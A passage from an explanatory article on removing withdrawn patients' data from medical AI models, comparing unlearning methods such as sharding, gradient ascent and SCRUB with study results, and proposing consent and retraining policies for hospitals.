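| 50 | 18.5 | 92% | 250% |
| 158 | Almost exactly 20 | 100% | 790% |

UK Biobank had 158 confirmed withdrawals over the attempted sale of its data. People tend to withdraw in bursts after bad news, and sharding saves less retraining when many people withdraw at once. A developer could use 1,000 shards, so that 50 withdrawals would affect only about 49 of them. But each shard would then contain only 200 mammograms, and if one mammogram in 200 shows a tumour, each shard's model would have an average of one tumour to learn from.

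Approximate methods avoid retraining. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses the usual training process by adjusting the model to increase its error on the withdrawn records. Developers often also train the model further on everyone else's records so that it keeps its other abilities. Certified methods give a mathematical guarantee about how much influence the withdrawn records could still have, but Porter and colleagues say these methods mostly work for simpler models.

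### Whether unlearning removes the data

In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested four approximate methods on models that infer ten common diagnoses from hospital notes. In one test, they tried to remove 128 of 30,257 training records. The table shows some results for one model, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on new records | Accuracy on the 128 removed records |
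|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fully retrained without the 128 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the other records | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed the model. SCRUB had the best overall balance, according to Sharma and colleagues. It trains the model to keep its old answers for the remaining patients but move away from its old answers for the removed ones. Yet in this test, the resulting model was slightly more accurate on the removed records than the original, so it is hard to say that SCRUB removed their influence. An attack that detects whether a record was in the training data barely worked even on the original model, so it could not provide much evidence of removal either.

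Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, made the test clearer by starting with a model that had memorised a lot. They assigned 64 patients' chest X-rays and reports to eight invented institutions and trained a model to answer questions about them. They then tried to remove two institutions' data from the model. Before removal, its answers about those data scored 98.1 out of 100. Full retraining reduced the score to 19.1, but the best approximate method, which the team had developed, reduced it only to 38.6.

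That method also lowered the score on the remaining institutions' data to 53.2, compared with 97.6 after retraining. Some of this loss was deliberate, because Wu and colleagues tuned all the approximate methods to score roughly 45 to 60 on this data to compare them fairly. On multiple-choice questions about the removed data, the adjusted model still answered 98.2% correctly, compared with 68.6% for the retrained model. A company that relied on this method could tell patients it had processed their withdrawal while the model still held much of what it had learned from their data.

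Unlearning can also harm other patients. In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed a random 1%, 5% and 10% of the training records from models that predict COVID-19, shock or death in hospital. Existing unlearning methods made the models' performance more uneven between ethnic groups and between hospitals. Chen and colleagues designed a method that reduced this problem. Real withdrawals could have a larger effect than random removals if they are concentrated in one group, as refusals were among Moroccan-born patients at Radboud.

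Even a perfect method for removing a patient's data from a trained model has to find all the relevant text. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that general language models memorise by combining similar passages, and that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so deleting a single note may achieve little if ten similar ones stay in the training data.

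### Does one record matter?

Developers can reasonably argue that one person's withdrawal should not affect a finished model. The woman's mammogram is one of 200,000, and removing it would probably not change any diagnosis. Retraining would cost money and use energy, and the new version might be worse for some patients. If the model is also anonymous, retraining it would not give her any more privacy.

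But the argument that her contribution is negligible applies equally to each of the other 199,999 women. If 20,000 of them withdrew, the company could dismiss every request on that ground and still benefit from their data, a tenth of the training set. Because her contribution is so small, the company would also lose almost nothing by leaving her data out of future training. Retraining is expensive, but the company can choose when to do it.

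How quickly the company should act depends on what she objects to. If the model can reproduce her scan or reveal her diagnosis, she has a strong claim to prompt action, even if this means taking the model out of use. If she simply no longer wants to help the company, it seems fair to leave her image out starting with the next training run. Porter and colleagues are stricter. They regard approximate methods as a way to reduce risk, and say that withdrawn consent may require full retraining, a certified method or retiring the model.

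### Practical policies

The next table applies five policies to the woman's case if she withdraws in 2028.

| Policy | Effect of her withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off date before each training run | Too late for the 2027 model, but in time for the next run | People may not hear about the project until after the date |
| Exclusion from the next version | The company trains the next version without her image | There may be no next version |
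| An expiry date for each version | The 2027 model goes out of use by, say, 2031 | Hospitals could lose a useful tool if its replacement is late |
| Sharding with regular updates | The company retrains her shard at the next update | The company must plan for it from the start |
| Keeping patient records outside the model | The hospital deletes her record from the store that the model searches | It suits systems that look up documents, not those that learn from scans |

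O'Dea and colleagues combine the first two policies in their proposed mental health databank. Participants can withdraw their data from new training, but models already trained stay as they are. For each model, researchers record the datasets used, the dates and the participants' consent status. Without such records, a company might not know which of its models were trained on the woman's image.

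*Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* suggests a similar minimum for photographs of faces, with consent terms that should guarantee removal from future retraining and state that existing models may still be influenced by the person's photographs. A hospital can keep this modest promise, but a form that says "you can withdraw at any time" may lead patients to expect much more.

The promise needs to define "retraining" precisely. Companies often build a new version by training the old one further, which saves time, but the new version may retain what the old one learned from the data of people who have since withdrawn. Li and colleagues found that one medical model retained up to 87% of the text it had memorised in earlier training, mostly from public guidelines, after further training on other material. The hospital's contract should therefore require the company to build some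 versions, perhaps every two or three years, from a model that was never trained on the withdrawn images.

A workable policy would announce a cut-off date several weeks before each training run, apply all withdrawals on that date, and set an expiry date for every version of the model. The company would also test each version for memorisation before releasing it, and act sooner if it found that the model could expose someone. Requests from a whole community might need different terms. Porter and colleagues describe an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws its approval for a diabetes model. In that case, a research agreement could require the developer to remove both the community's data and its influence on the model.

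These policies are harder to enforce once other organisations have the model. A hospital that uses a model on a vendor's servers cannot inspect it, so Porter and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask vendors, before buying, for evidence that they can honour deletion requests. If another developer has adapted the model, unlearning the adaptation does not remove what the original model had learned. If the company publishes its detector for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Before releasing the mammograms, the hospital should find out whether the company plans to publish the detector, and tell the women while they can still keep their images out.
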